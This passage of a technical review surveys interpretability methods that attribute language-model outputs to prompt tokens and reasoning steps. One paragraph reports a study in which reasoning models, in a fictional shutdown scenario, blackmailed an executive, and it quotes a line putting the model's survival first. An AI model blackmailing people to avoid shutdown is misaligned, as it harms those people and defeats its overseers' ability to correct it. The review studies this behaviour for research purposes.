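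GIM did better at finding circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour. It averaged 2.13 on a public benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the next best method with results for every task. The two methods scored about the same on a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts. Edin and colleagues did not test what each change contributes to finding circuits. The higher temperature could matter more for this task, since circuits include the queries and keys whose gradients self-repair suppresses.

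### Disagreement with leave-one-out

A method can score well on deletion tests without predicting what happens when one word is missing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BERT by correlating each method's word scores with leave-one-out scores. The table also shows the paper's deletion measure, which is the difference between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first. Higher is better.

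| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. propose two causes for the low correlations. One is the equal split of relevance between the factors of a product. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. A network that computes it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes it as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

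They also trained small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, where the order of multiplication can change without affecting the output. AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can score equivalent models identically and still be inaccurate. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax fixes the order of the multiplications, so the experiment doesn't show how much error the equal split causes there. GIM splits products the same way and would have the same weakness.

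The other proposed cause is the softmax rule. When many scores are large but similar, attention spreads evenly and the local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token. Freezing the attention weights avoids the rule. In BERT, this raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.52, and the gain came mostly from the middle and later layers. On IMDb it made almost no difference. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) also found frozen attention more faithful than an equal split on Mistral, a larger model.

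A low correlation between LRP and leave-one-out can reflect a weakness in leave-one-out rather than in LRP. In the deletion test on IMDb, both versions of LRP ranked words about twice as well as leave-one-out did. Repetition in long reviews lowers leave-one-out scores, which may explain the difference. The results from You and colleagues are a good reason not to use LRP to predict the effect of removing a single word, but they are weaker evidence that LRP ranks words badly. They also come from BERT, not from a model that generates text.

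### Which output to differentiate

The methods above mostly explain one number, such as the logit of the chosen token. In open-ended writing or translation, that token is often one of many good continuations, and an explanation of its logit misses whatever made the whole group likely. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, leave the backward pass alone and change the output it starts from. Let $y$ be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of input token $t$. Each score is

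$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{T} J_t\rVert$$

where the direction $v$ determines what the score explains, and a single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens.

In the Semantic Scope, $v$ is the vector that turns $y$ into the logit of a chosen token, so this scope is the plain gradient method. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was given a description of a person, the Semantic Scope traced the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

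The Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident, so the scores show which words affect its confidence.

The Fisher Scope explains the whole probability distribution. A first derivative can't do this, because the distance between the original distribution and a slightly changed one is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Its slope there is zero for every word. The Fisher Scope uses the curvature instead, which depends on the probabilities $p$ and the matrix $W$ that turns $y$ into logits:

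$$F = W^{T}\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{T}\big)W$$

A small change to $y$ alters the distribution most when it is along the direction $v$. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and rows $w_1$ and $w_2$ of $W$, then $F = p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^T$. In that case $v$ lies along $w_1-w_2$, and the Fisher Scope becomes the contrastive score between the two tokens. With more candidates, the Fisher Scope extends this comparison without requiring anyone to name an alternative token.

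Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zeros. They used passages whose last word depends on distant context (LAMBADA) and translations from German. The best scope beat the best older method significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but often by a small margin. On LAMBADA with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average drop in log probability across deletion levels was 1.32 for the Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. Neither the Fisher nor the Temperature Scope uses the identity of the correct word, although the test measures that word's probability.

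In this study, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Edin and colleagues' tests it failed almost completely on a model of the same family and size. The two studies used different tasks and different ways of removing words, so neither result is enough to judge how well integrated gradients works on that model.

The scopes do not correct any of the distortions in the backward pass. Their scores have no sign, like other scores based on a vector's length. In one test on random number sequences, early tokens got high scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink.

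### Whether a modified gradient describes the original model

GIM and LRP leave the model's forward computation unchanged but alter the derivative, so their scores are no longer the slope of the function the model computes. Ali and colleagues justify freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors as a local linear approximation. The frozen model gives the same output as the real model for the prompt being explained, but it may give a different output for any other prompt, because the real model's weights and factors would change.

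Freezing the normalisation can hide real effects. In the example with inputs of 3 and 4, removing the second input would raise the first output from 0.6 to 1, but the frozen version gives the second input a score of zero. GIM's higher temperature can instead exaggerate effects. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, lowering only one of the 4s to 0 reduces the output by 0.009, but GIM predicts a fall of 0.12, about fourteen times the actual fall.

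Edin and colleagues reply that the right estimate depends on the causal question. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would have died without either one of the shots, so considering each shot separately makes both soldiers look innocent. If a change to the prompt would affect several attention scores together, their joint effect matters, and the ordinary gradient estimates it badly. If the change would affect only one of them, the ordinary gradient is the better guide. GIM always assumes that all interacting scores change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive, because it is hard to tell which scores deep in a network a given change will affect. They also admit that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes more to the queries than to the keys.

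This defence is partly convincing. There is no special reason to treat the exact gradient as the right explanation either, since it describes tiny changes to word embeddings that no real edit produces. But on this account, a GIM score estimates what would happen if several things changed at once, so users should not treat it as the effect of deleting one sentence.

The deletion tests used the original models, so they show that the modified scores contain information about how those models behave. For a particular prompt, the safest use is to rank the candidates with the gradient and then check the top ones by intervening on the unmodified model, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for attribution patching. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate what the ranking has missed. If those groups have little effect, the ranking is unlikely to have missed components with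 large effects, although it could still have missed some whose effects cancel within a group.

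## Tracing influence through generated reasoning

Even a perfect gradient would explain only one prediction, while a reasoning model may make thousands before it reaches an answer. Suppose the prompt is "A shop has 3 crates of 12 bottles. It sells 10 bottles." The model writes "The shop starts with 36 bottles" and then answers 26. To get 26, it can use the 36 in its own text and needs only the 10 from the prompt. An attribution for the answer may therefore assign almost no influence to the prompt's first sentence, although the model calculated the 36 from it.

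Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B, on a task that requires following a value through a chain of variables. The model's reasoning received about 80% of the answer's attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% when the model answered directly to under 10% when it reasoned first, even though the ranking excluded everything the model had written. This pilot used a single example, so the numbers are only illustrative.

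Researchers often discard the scores on generated text and rescale the rest to sum to 1, but this doesn't change how the prompt sentences rank. AT2 can score sentences in the reasoning as sources, so it could show that the answer relied on the 36, but not where the 36 came from.

### Summing over paths

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) proposed CAGE, a method that traces influence back through the reasoning. It builds a token influence graph whose nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the response, with edges from earlier nodes to later ones.

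CAGE first applies an existing attribution method, the base method, to every generated sentence. This gives a raw score $T_{ij}$ for the influence of each earlier sentence $j$ on sentence $i$. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum, so the weights of the edges into each generated sentence add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}$$

The influence along a path is the product of its edge weights, and the total influence of one sentence on another is the sum over all paths between them. The matrix $A$ covers paths with one edge, $A^2$ covers paths with two, and so on. Because edges only run forward, the series ends, and it has a closed form:

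$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

In the bottle example, suppose the step draws 0.9 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer draws 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.2 from the second and 0.7 from the step. The direct scores favour the second sentence by two to one. The path totals are

$$0.1 + 0.7\times0.9 = 0.73, \qquad 0.2 + 0.7\times0.1 = 0.27$$

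so the first sentence now comes out well ahead. The totals for the prompt always sum to 1 for each sentence that CAGE explains. The calculation is close to attention rollout, with sentences in place of layers, and Walker and Ewetz cite rollout as a precedent for the normalisation.

### Results with five base methods

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). They used five base methods:

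- integrated gradients with 20 steps
- attention multiplied by integrated gradients
- perturbation, which replaces a sentence with end-of-text markers and records the drop in log probability
- context length probing (CLP), which makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole output distribution
- ReAGent, which replaces a sentence with text that another model predicts

Of the three datasets, Math consists of short arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. MorehopQA questions require several facts and a further step of reasoning. In Facts, the prompt lists nine Wikipedia claims and the response repeats three of them, so the task involves retrieval but little reasoning.

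Walker and Ewetz measured coverage on Math. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table shows coverage first with direct scores and then with CAGE.

| Base method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
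| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| CLP | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Perturbation | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases. All three losses came from methods that use integrated gradients, in the two larger models. The losses are tiny, as is the one gain for such a method in those models, so the path sum seems to have made no difference there. Coverage also assumes that a good explanation spreads its scores evenly over the relevant sentences. A model need not depend on them evenly, so coverage tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

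The faithfulness test masked prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded the probability of the original output. The area under the resulting probability curve, or deletion area, is lower for a better ranking. A second measure, MAS, adds a penalty when the size of the scores doesn't match the size of the drops in probability. CAGE scored better in all 120 comparisons over the four models and three datasets, including those with integrated gradients. The average improvement was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. Some differences were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185 for CLP on Facts, and the two measures overlap, but a gain in every comparison is still good evidence that the direct scores leave out something that matters to the output.

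### One hop or all paths

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated sentence, or for every token if the graph is to show tokens. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, avoids this by treating a whole stretch of text as one target. It uses the same kind of score as ALTI, which measures how close the vector contributed by a token comes to the total. The vector $v_j$ that a head can copy from token $j$ is the same for every position that reads it, and only the attention weight differs. For a target span $S$, the contributions therefore add up to

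$$F_{j\to S} = v_j\sum_{i\in S} a_{ij}$$

FlashTrace sums the attention weights first, which is cheap, and processes the long vector once instead of once per target token.

Its first pass attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. The next pass, called a hop, targets the reasoning and weights each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. In the bottle example, one hop gives the first sentence a score of 0.73, as CAGE does. If the model had written two reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, one hop would trace the answer's credit back only to the first step, and a second hop would be needed to trace it to the prompt.

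For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds. The fastest older method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took more than 38 minutes because it explains the target tokens one at a time. FlashTrace is somewhat less accurate than tracing every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, separate tracing improved the deletion area from 0.128 to 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. Pan and colleagues also note that opposing vectors could cancel when FlashTrace adds up the vectors in a span, though they did not see this harm the results.

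The benefit of the hops is hard to find in their results. On MorehopQA, the deletion area got slightly worse, from 0.127 without hops to 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but the only improvement was in MAS, from 0.209 to 0.205. FlashTrace already beat IFR, which had a deletion area of 0.146, without any hops. The lack of a clear benefit is surprising because the test measured the probability of the whole response, and the hops are what bring the reasoning into the explanation. Measuring the whole response also put the older methods at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues had them explain only the answer.

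Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found a much larger benefit in models that reason about images. Their method, VTrace, computes a matrix $\widehat W$ of direct scores between all pairs of tokens, including image patches, and sums over all paths:

$$R = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths. At its default of 1, the sum is the same one CAGE uses. But VTrace divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, so the weights into a token don't have to sum to 1. A direct score measures how well the vector copied from a token aligns with what attention adds at the receiving position, after subtracting the average vector for images or for text. VTrace then runs the model three more times, masking the image, the text, or both, to determine how to split the total score between image and text.

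On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTrace's deletion area for image and text together was 18.0% lower than that of the best of seven competing methods, which included FlashTrace. Removing the path sum raised the deletion area from 0.187 to 0.273. Including longer paths also increased the image's share of the answer's credit, from 0.7% with direct edges alone to 1.6% with paths of up to two edges, 6.2% with paths of up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths.

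| | CAGE | FlashTrace | VTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | any base method | similar to ALTI | copied vectors and attention |
| Paths | all | usually one hop | all |
| Negative influence | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Reported time | one attribution per generated sentence | under 20 s for 5,000 target tokens | 0.26 s (median) for a full response |

The times come from different hardware and responses of different lengths, so they do not show which method is faster. VTrace has to store a score for every pair of tokens and used 31 GB of memory at about 3,000 tokens.

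Pan and colleagues conclude that one hop is enough, while Yuan and colleagues got better results using all paths. Part of the difference may arise because VTrace also has edges between input tokens, so a path can run from an image patch to a word in the question before the model has written anything. Some of VTrace's benefit may therefore have little to do with written reasoning. The best setting also depends on the direct scores. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same sum to IFR's scores, it worked best with $\gamma$ around 0.5, which halves a path's weight for every edge.

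Following influence backwards also helps in long conversations with AI agents, where an early message may affect a reply only through several others. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each intermediate reply back through its own context. With one attribution method, this raised the share of true sources found on the TauBench benchmark from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. But tracing also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a scorer that compared texts by meaning and used nothing from inside the model. A method can therefore find the right source without tracing the model's computation, so recall of known sources is weak evidence of faithfulness.

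### Multiplying and adding influence

Walker and Ewetz describe their graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation". Pan and colleagues similarly say their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not the token's direct causal effect. The edges come from the model, but multiplying them and adding up the paths simplifies what the model computes.

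Multiplication assumes that the answer uses every part of a step equally. Suppose the model had written "Maria's shop starts with 36 bottles", and this step drew 0.6 from a sentence introducing Maria and 0.4 from the sentence about the crates. The answer draws 0.7 from the step but uses only the number. Multiplying still gives the sentence about Maria 0.42 and the sentence about the crates 0.28 through this step. Smaller nodes reduce this error but don't remove it, because even the vector at a single token mixes information from several sources.

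Adding the scores also causes problems, as with any additive score, when the model needs two inputs together, here the 3 and the 12. The first sentence's total of 0.73 is a share of credit and does not predict how far the probability of the answer would fall without that sentence.

CAGE normalises edge weights to sum to 1, which also assumes that no part of a step comes from what the model learned in training. If a model writes "Paris is the capital of France" from memory, the prompt may have had almost no influence on that sentence. Normalisation still turns raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 into 0.67 and 0.33, and CAGE then traces all the credit for the step back to the prompt.

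The graph also inherits the errors of its base method. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, direct scores from integrated gradients covered more relevant sentences than CAGE did with perturbation (0.551 against 0.420). In the 8-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients did badly with or without the path sum. Errors can also build up along a chain. If each edge assigns 90% of the credit correctly, a path of five edges assigns only $0.9^5$, or 59%, correctly.

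Perturbation also has its usual problem of underrating information that the model can get from more than one place. When it replaces the step about 36 bottles, the model may redo the multiplication from the numbers in the prompt. The step then gets a low score even though the model used it, and CAGE sends too little credit through it.

A single edge that averages over all layers can also hide differences between them. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues used attention and gradients to map influence between reasoning steps. They found that in several models, the shallow layers focused on the current step and barely used the earlier text.

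### Dropping negative influence

Suppose the bottle prompt also says "One of the crates may be empty." This makes the step about 36 bottles less likely, but the model writes it anyway. CAGE gives the sentence a zero for that step, the same as it would give an irrelevant sentence. A sentence can also support the answer indirectly by making a misleading step less likely. CAGE misses this support because it drops both negative edges, the one from the sentence to the step and the one from the step to the answer.

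Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values would make the sums unstable, with signs flipping from step to step and totals growing out of control. They tested this on 100 MorehopQA questions. The table shows the perturbation scores, where lower is better.

| Version | Qwen 8B, deletion area | Qwen 8B, MAS | Qwen 14B, deletion area | Qwen 14B, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.241 | 0.360 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
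| CAGE | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.179 |
| CAGE without normalisation | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| CAGE without normalisation or clipping | 0.214 | 0.332 | 0.180 | 0.254 |

Most of the harm came from removing the normalisation. Allowing negative values made little further difference, except to MAS in the larger model. Walker and Ewetz did not test a version that keeps the signs and still normalises, for example by dividing by the sum of absolute values. Their experiment therefore supports normalising, but it doesn't show that negative influence must be removed.

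Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the signs and do without a token influence graph. Their method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the full prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability among those tokens. The backward pass replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs. If an operation turned $a_0$ into $h_0$ in one run and $a_1$ into $h_1$ in the other, that slope is

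$$\frac{h_1-h_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

This measures the actual change, so a saturated function no longer gets a score of zero. The scores of all the masked tokens add up to the measured difference.

DeltaTrace can do without paths because it explains the whole response and not just the answer:

$$\log P(\text{response}) = \log P(\text{step}\mid\text{prompt}) + \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},\text{step})$$

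The sentence about the crates gets its credit from the first term, without any multiplication. However, this method counts every step, including digressions that did not affect the answer, whereas CAGE can give such steps little weight.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a smaller deletion area than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. DeltaTrace's area was 0.232 on competition mathematics and 0.070 on MorehopQA, compared with 0.349 and 0.128 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on the other three tasks, which ask for several separate items from a long text. The two methods took about the same time.

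It is unclear how much of DeltaTrace's lead over FlashTrace comes from the signs of its scores. For MAS, Liang and colleagues set the final negative scores to zero, and DeltaTrace still beat FlashTrace on 11 tasks. Keeping the signs during the calculation may have helped, but the choice of target may also have helped, because the test measures the whole response, which is what DeltaTrace explains.

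The comparison by Liang and colleagues also casts doubt on an earlier result that favoured FlashTrace. On one variable-tracing task, Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace placed 75.5% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, against 25.3% for IFR. Liang and colleagues counted only tokens in the body of the passage and got 68.3% for FlashTrace, with three hops, and 70.1% for IFR. Averaged over four such tasks, IFR and AttnLRP, which don't trace influence back through the reasoning, both reached about 79%, slightly ahead of FlashTrace at 77%. The apparent failure of direct scores on these tasks therefore depended heavily on which tokens could be ranked.

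### Reasoning that stays fixed

All these methods explain a response the model has already written, and the deletion tests keep its text in place. If a test masks the first sentence, about the crates, but leaves "The shop starts with 36 bottles", the model can still work out 26. A test that measured only the answer would then favour the direct scores, which rank the second sentence highest. A test that measures the whole response would favour the first sentence, because without it the model has no basis for 36.

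Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The direct scores measure what the output depended on once the step was there, while the path totals also include what led to the step. Neither predicts what the model would have written without the first sentence. Finding that out requires changing the text and letting the model continue from there.

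## Experiments that remove or rewrite reasoning steps

Suppose a model solving the bottle problem writes "The shop starts with 36 bottles" and then "36 − 10 = 26". If someone deletes the first sentence and keeps the second, the model assigns the second a much lower probability. If they delete the first sentence and let the model write the rest again, it may work out the 36 one line later and still answer 26. In that case, deleting the sentence changed the wording of the response but not the answer. These results don't show whether the sentence gives the reason for the answer, since the model might have remembered a similar problem from training.

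A heat map over reasoning text could be explaining the wording, the answer or the model's reason for the answer. Each needs its own experiment, and the same reasoning step can have a large effect in one experiment and almost none in another.

### Effects on the wording of one response

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure effects on wording with a method called AttriCoT. It splits the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and deletes one unit at a time. After each deletion, it runs the model on the remaining text and records the average log probability per token of every later unit. One run covers all the later units. AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each output unit $y_t$:

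$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t\mid\text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{k<t}\beta_{k,t}\,z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{k,t}$ is the score of unit $k$ for unit $t$. If each run deletes one unit and the fit has no penalty on the coefficients, $\beta_{k,t}$ is the leave-one-out score. Doubling the number of runs by also deleting pairs of units improved the results only slightly.

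Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic problems. They deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the log probability of a later unit dropped. The table shows the area under the curve of this drop for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where higher is better. Masking hides a sentence from every attention head and measures the change in the predictions for later tokens. "DS" marks models trained on the output of a DeepSeek model.

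| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking, as published | 183 | 169 | 116 | 99 |
| Masking, without a logarithm | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

Wei and colleagues report that AttriCoT's gain over masking on GSM8K is up to 15 to 30%. Against the better version of masking, in the third row, the gain is 3 to 19%. AttriCoT also led in nearly every case on the other datasets, though masking did slightly better on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. Like other leave-one-out methods, AttriCoT has an advantage on a deletion test. More surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B (last row), a much larger model, ranked the units' importance far less accurately when given the same text.

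AttriCoT has the usual weaknesses of single deletions, including the unnatural text they leave behind. A heat map of its scores can still help someone find where a line came from, such as the step that introduced a wrong number. But the map is not a good guide to which steps the answer depended on. If one step calls the number of bottles $k$, every later sentence containing $k$ becomes less likely without that step, even though the model could have reached the answer, 26, with any other letter.

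### Effects on the final answer

To measure effects on the answer, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a response at a sentence $S_i$ and let the model write the rest again 100 times. They do this once with $S_i$ in place and once without it, when the model writes some other sentence $T_i$ instead. The importance of $S_i$ is the distance between the two distributions of final answers:

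$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ denotes the answers with $S_i$, and $A'$ denotes the answers without it. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning, because we would learn nothing about the original sentence from a paraphrase.

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect response to each. They first tried a less computationally demanding test, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. Calculations had the largest effect in that test. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked, probably because the choice of plan largely determines the calculations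 that follow.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model started to convert the number to decimal, and from there its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this change because the model had not yet calculated anything.

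Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a similar measure, the change in the probability of reaching the original answer. Two sentences in a response to a geometry problem began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible mistake. One left the probability unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%, though someone colouring the response by hand would have had little reason to treat them differently.

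Resampling finds the points where the outcome could still change, which are not always the steps the answer depends on. If a model nearly always calculates the 36 in some form, replacing that sentence rarely changes the answer, so its importance is close to zero. Du and colleagues seem to overlook this when they interpret their results for Qwen3-1.7B. When they switched on its thinking mode, the share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the resampled endings contain reasoning too, so the result shows only that the model reliably reached the right answer, and it might well have failed without that reasoning.

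A removed idea can also come back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays away, and compute its importance only from endings in which it never returns. They applied this method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which a company's AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They studied responses in which the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive, disappeared for good after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues caution that this does not settle whether self-preservation plays some part inside the model.

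In the same study, handwritten replacement sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues studied responses that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 new endings per sentence would mean about 14,400 endings. If each is half as long as the original response, explaining one response takes roughly 30 million tokens. AttriCoT would need about 150 runs and would not generate any new text. Macar and colleagues call the compute required for resampling their main limitation and recommend the method for research more than for live monitoring.

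Masking is a poor substitute for resampling. The two methods' scores for pairs of sentences had a correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that resampling is noisy and masking captures only direct effects. But the correlation is too low for a heat map made by masking to show which steps changed the answer.

### The commitment boundary

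Models often go on writing after the answer has stopped changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where this begins in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B, using two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each response after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$, the probability of its most likely first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

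$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence that commitment is sudden. The formula alone doesn't show this, because every response has a largest rise. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking.

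Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in only 61%. With half of the numbers changed, these rates fell to 72% and 27%, respectively.

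The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Changes after the boundary left the correct earlier numbers in place, while changes before it left the model no later text that might have corrected them. When the later numbers were wrong, 72% of the answers stayed the same but 28% changed, so the claim that this text has little or no influence is too strong. Some of those answers may have changed because the model copied an altered statement of the answer.

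The boundary also depends on forced answers, which miss the turning points that resampling finds. In the base-16 example, the boundary would probably fall near the calculation that gives 19, well after sentence 13 had steered the model toward the right answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer may make a model commit to one it would have reconsidered. They also left out responses where the reasoning raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5, so their numbers apply to problems where reasoning clearly helped.

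Scalena and colleagues used the boundary to end reasoning early. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the model had settled on its answer. On one mathematics dataset, stopping at that point saved 26% of the reasoning tokens and kept 98% of the full accuracy. A less cautious stopping rule saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. High scores near the end of a heat map can therefore be misleading, because an attribution for the final answer may highlight the last sentence that repeats "26" even though the model had settled on that answer many sentences earlier.

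### Importance in the model's activations

Probes can also predict which steps matter. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, count a step as important if the model no longer reaches the right answer without it. For five reasoning models and two mathematics datasets, they took the shortest opening part of each response that was enough for the model to reach the right answer, leaving out sentences that only stated the answer. They then tried to delete the remaining steps one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and judged the ranking by how few steps were left at the end.

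Ranking by gradients left 18% to 31% of the steps, a random order left 22% to 33%, and a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, left 31% to 43%. Gradients beat the random order in nine of ten cases, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while Gemini's ranking did worse than the random order. These results modestly support using gradient heat maps on reasoning and give a clear reason for caution about judging a step's importance by reading it.

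Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for Gemini. Activations at a step don't depend on later text, so the signal the probes use exists before the model writes the steps that will rely on that step.

The comparison with Gemini favours the probes, because they learned from labelled steps and Gemini had none. But ModernBERT, a small text model trained on labels, also did worse than the probes. Du and colleagues, who measured importance by resampling, trained larger models to spot important steps from the text. Those models came close to the best possible result on responses with wrong answers, but recovered only a small part of what was predictable on responses with correct answers. So training helps, but much of what makes a step important doesn't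 seem to be visible in its wording.

The labels are less certain than the probes' accuracy suggests. They came from the gradient ranking, so the probes may partly have learned to predict large gradients. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test with other labels. They also left out steps in the middle of the ranking, which made the task easier. Even an accurate probe only scores each step and does not explain why it matters.

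### Reasons that the text leaves out

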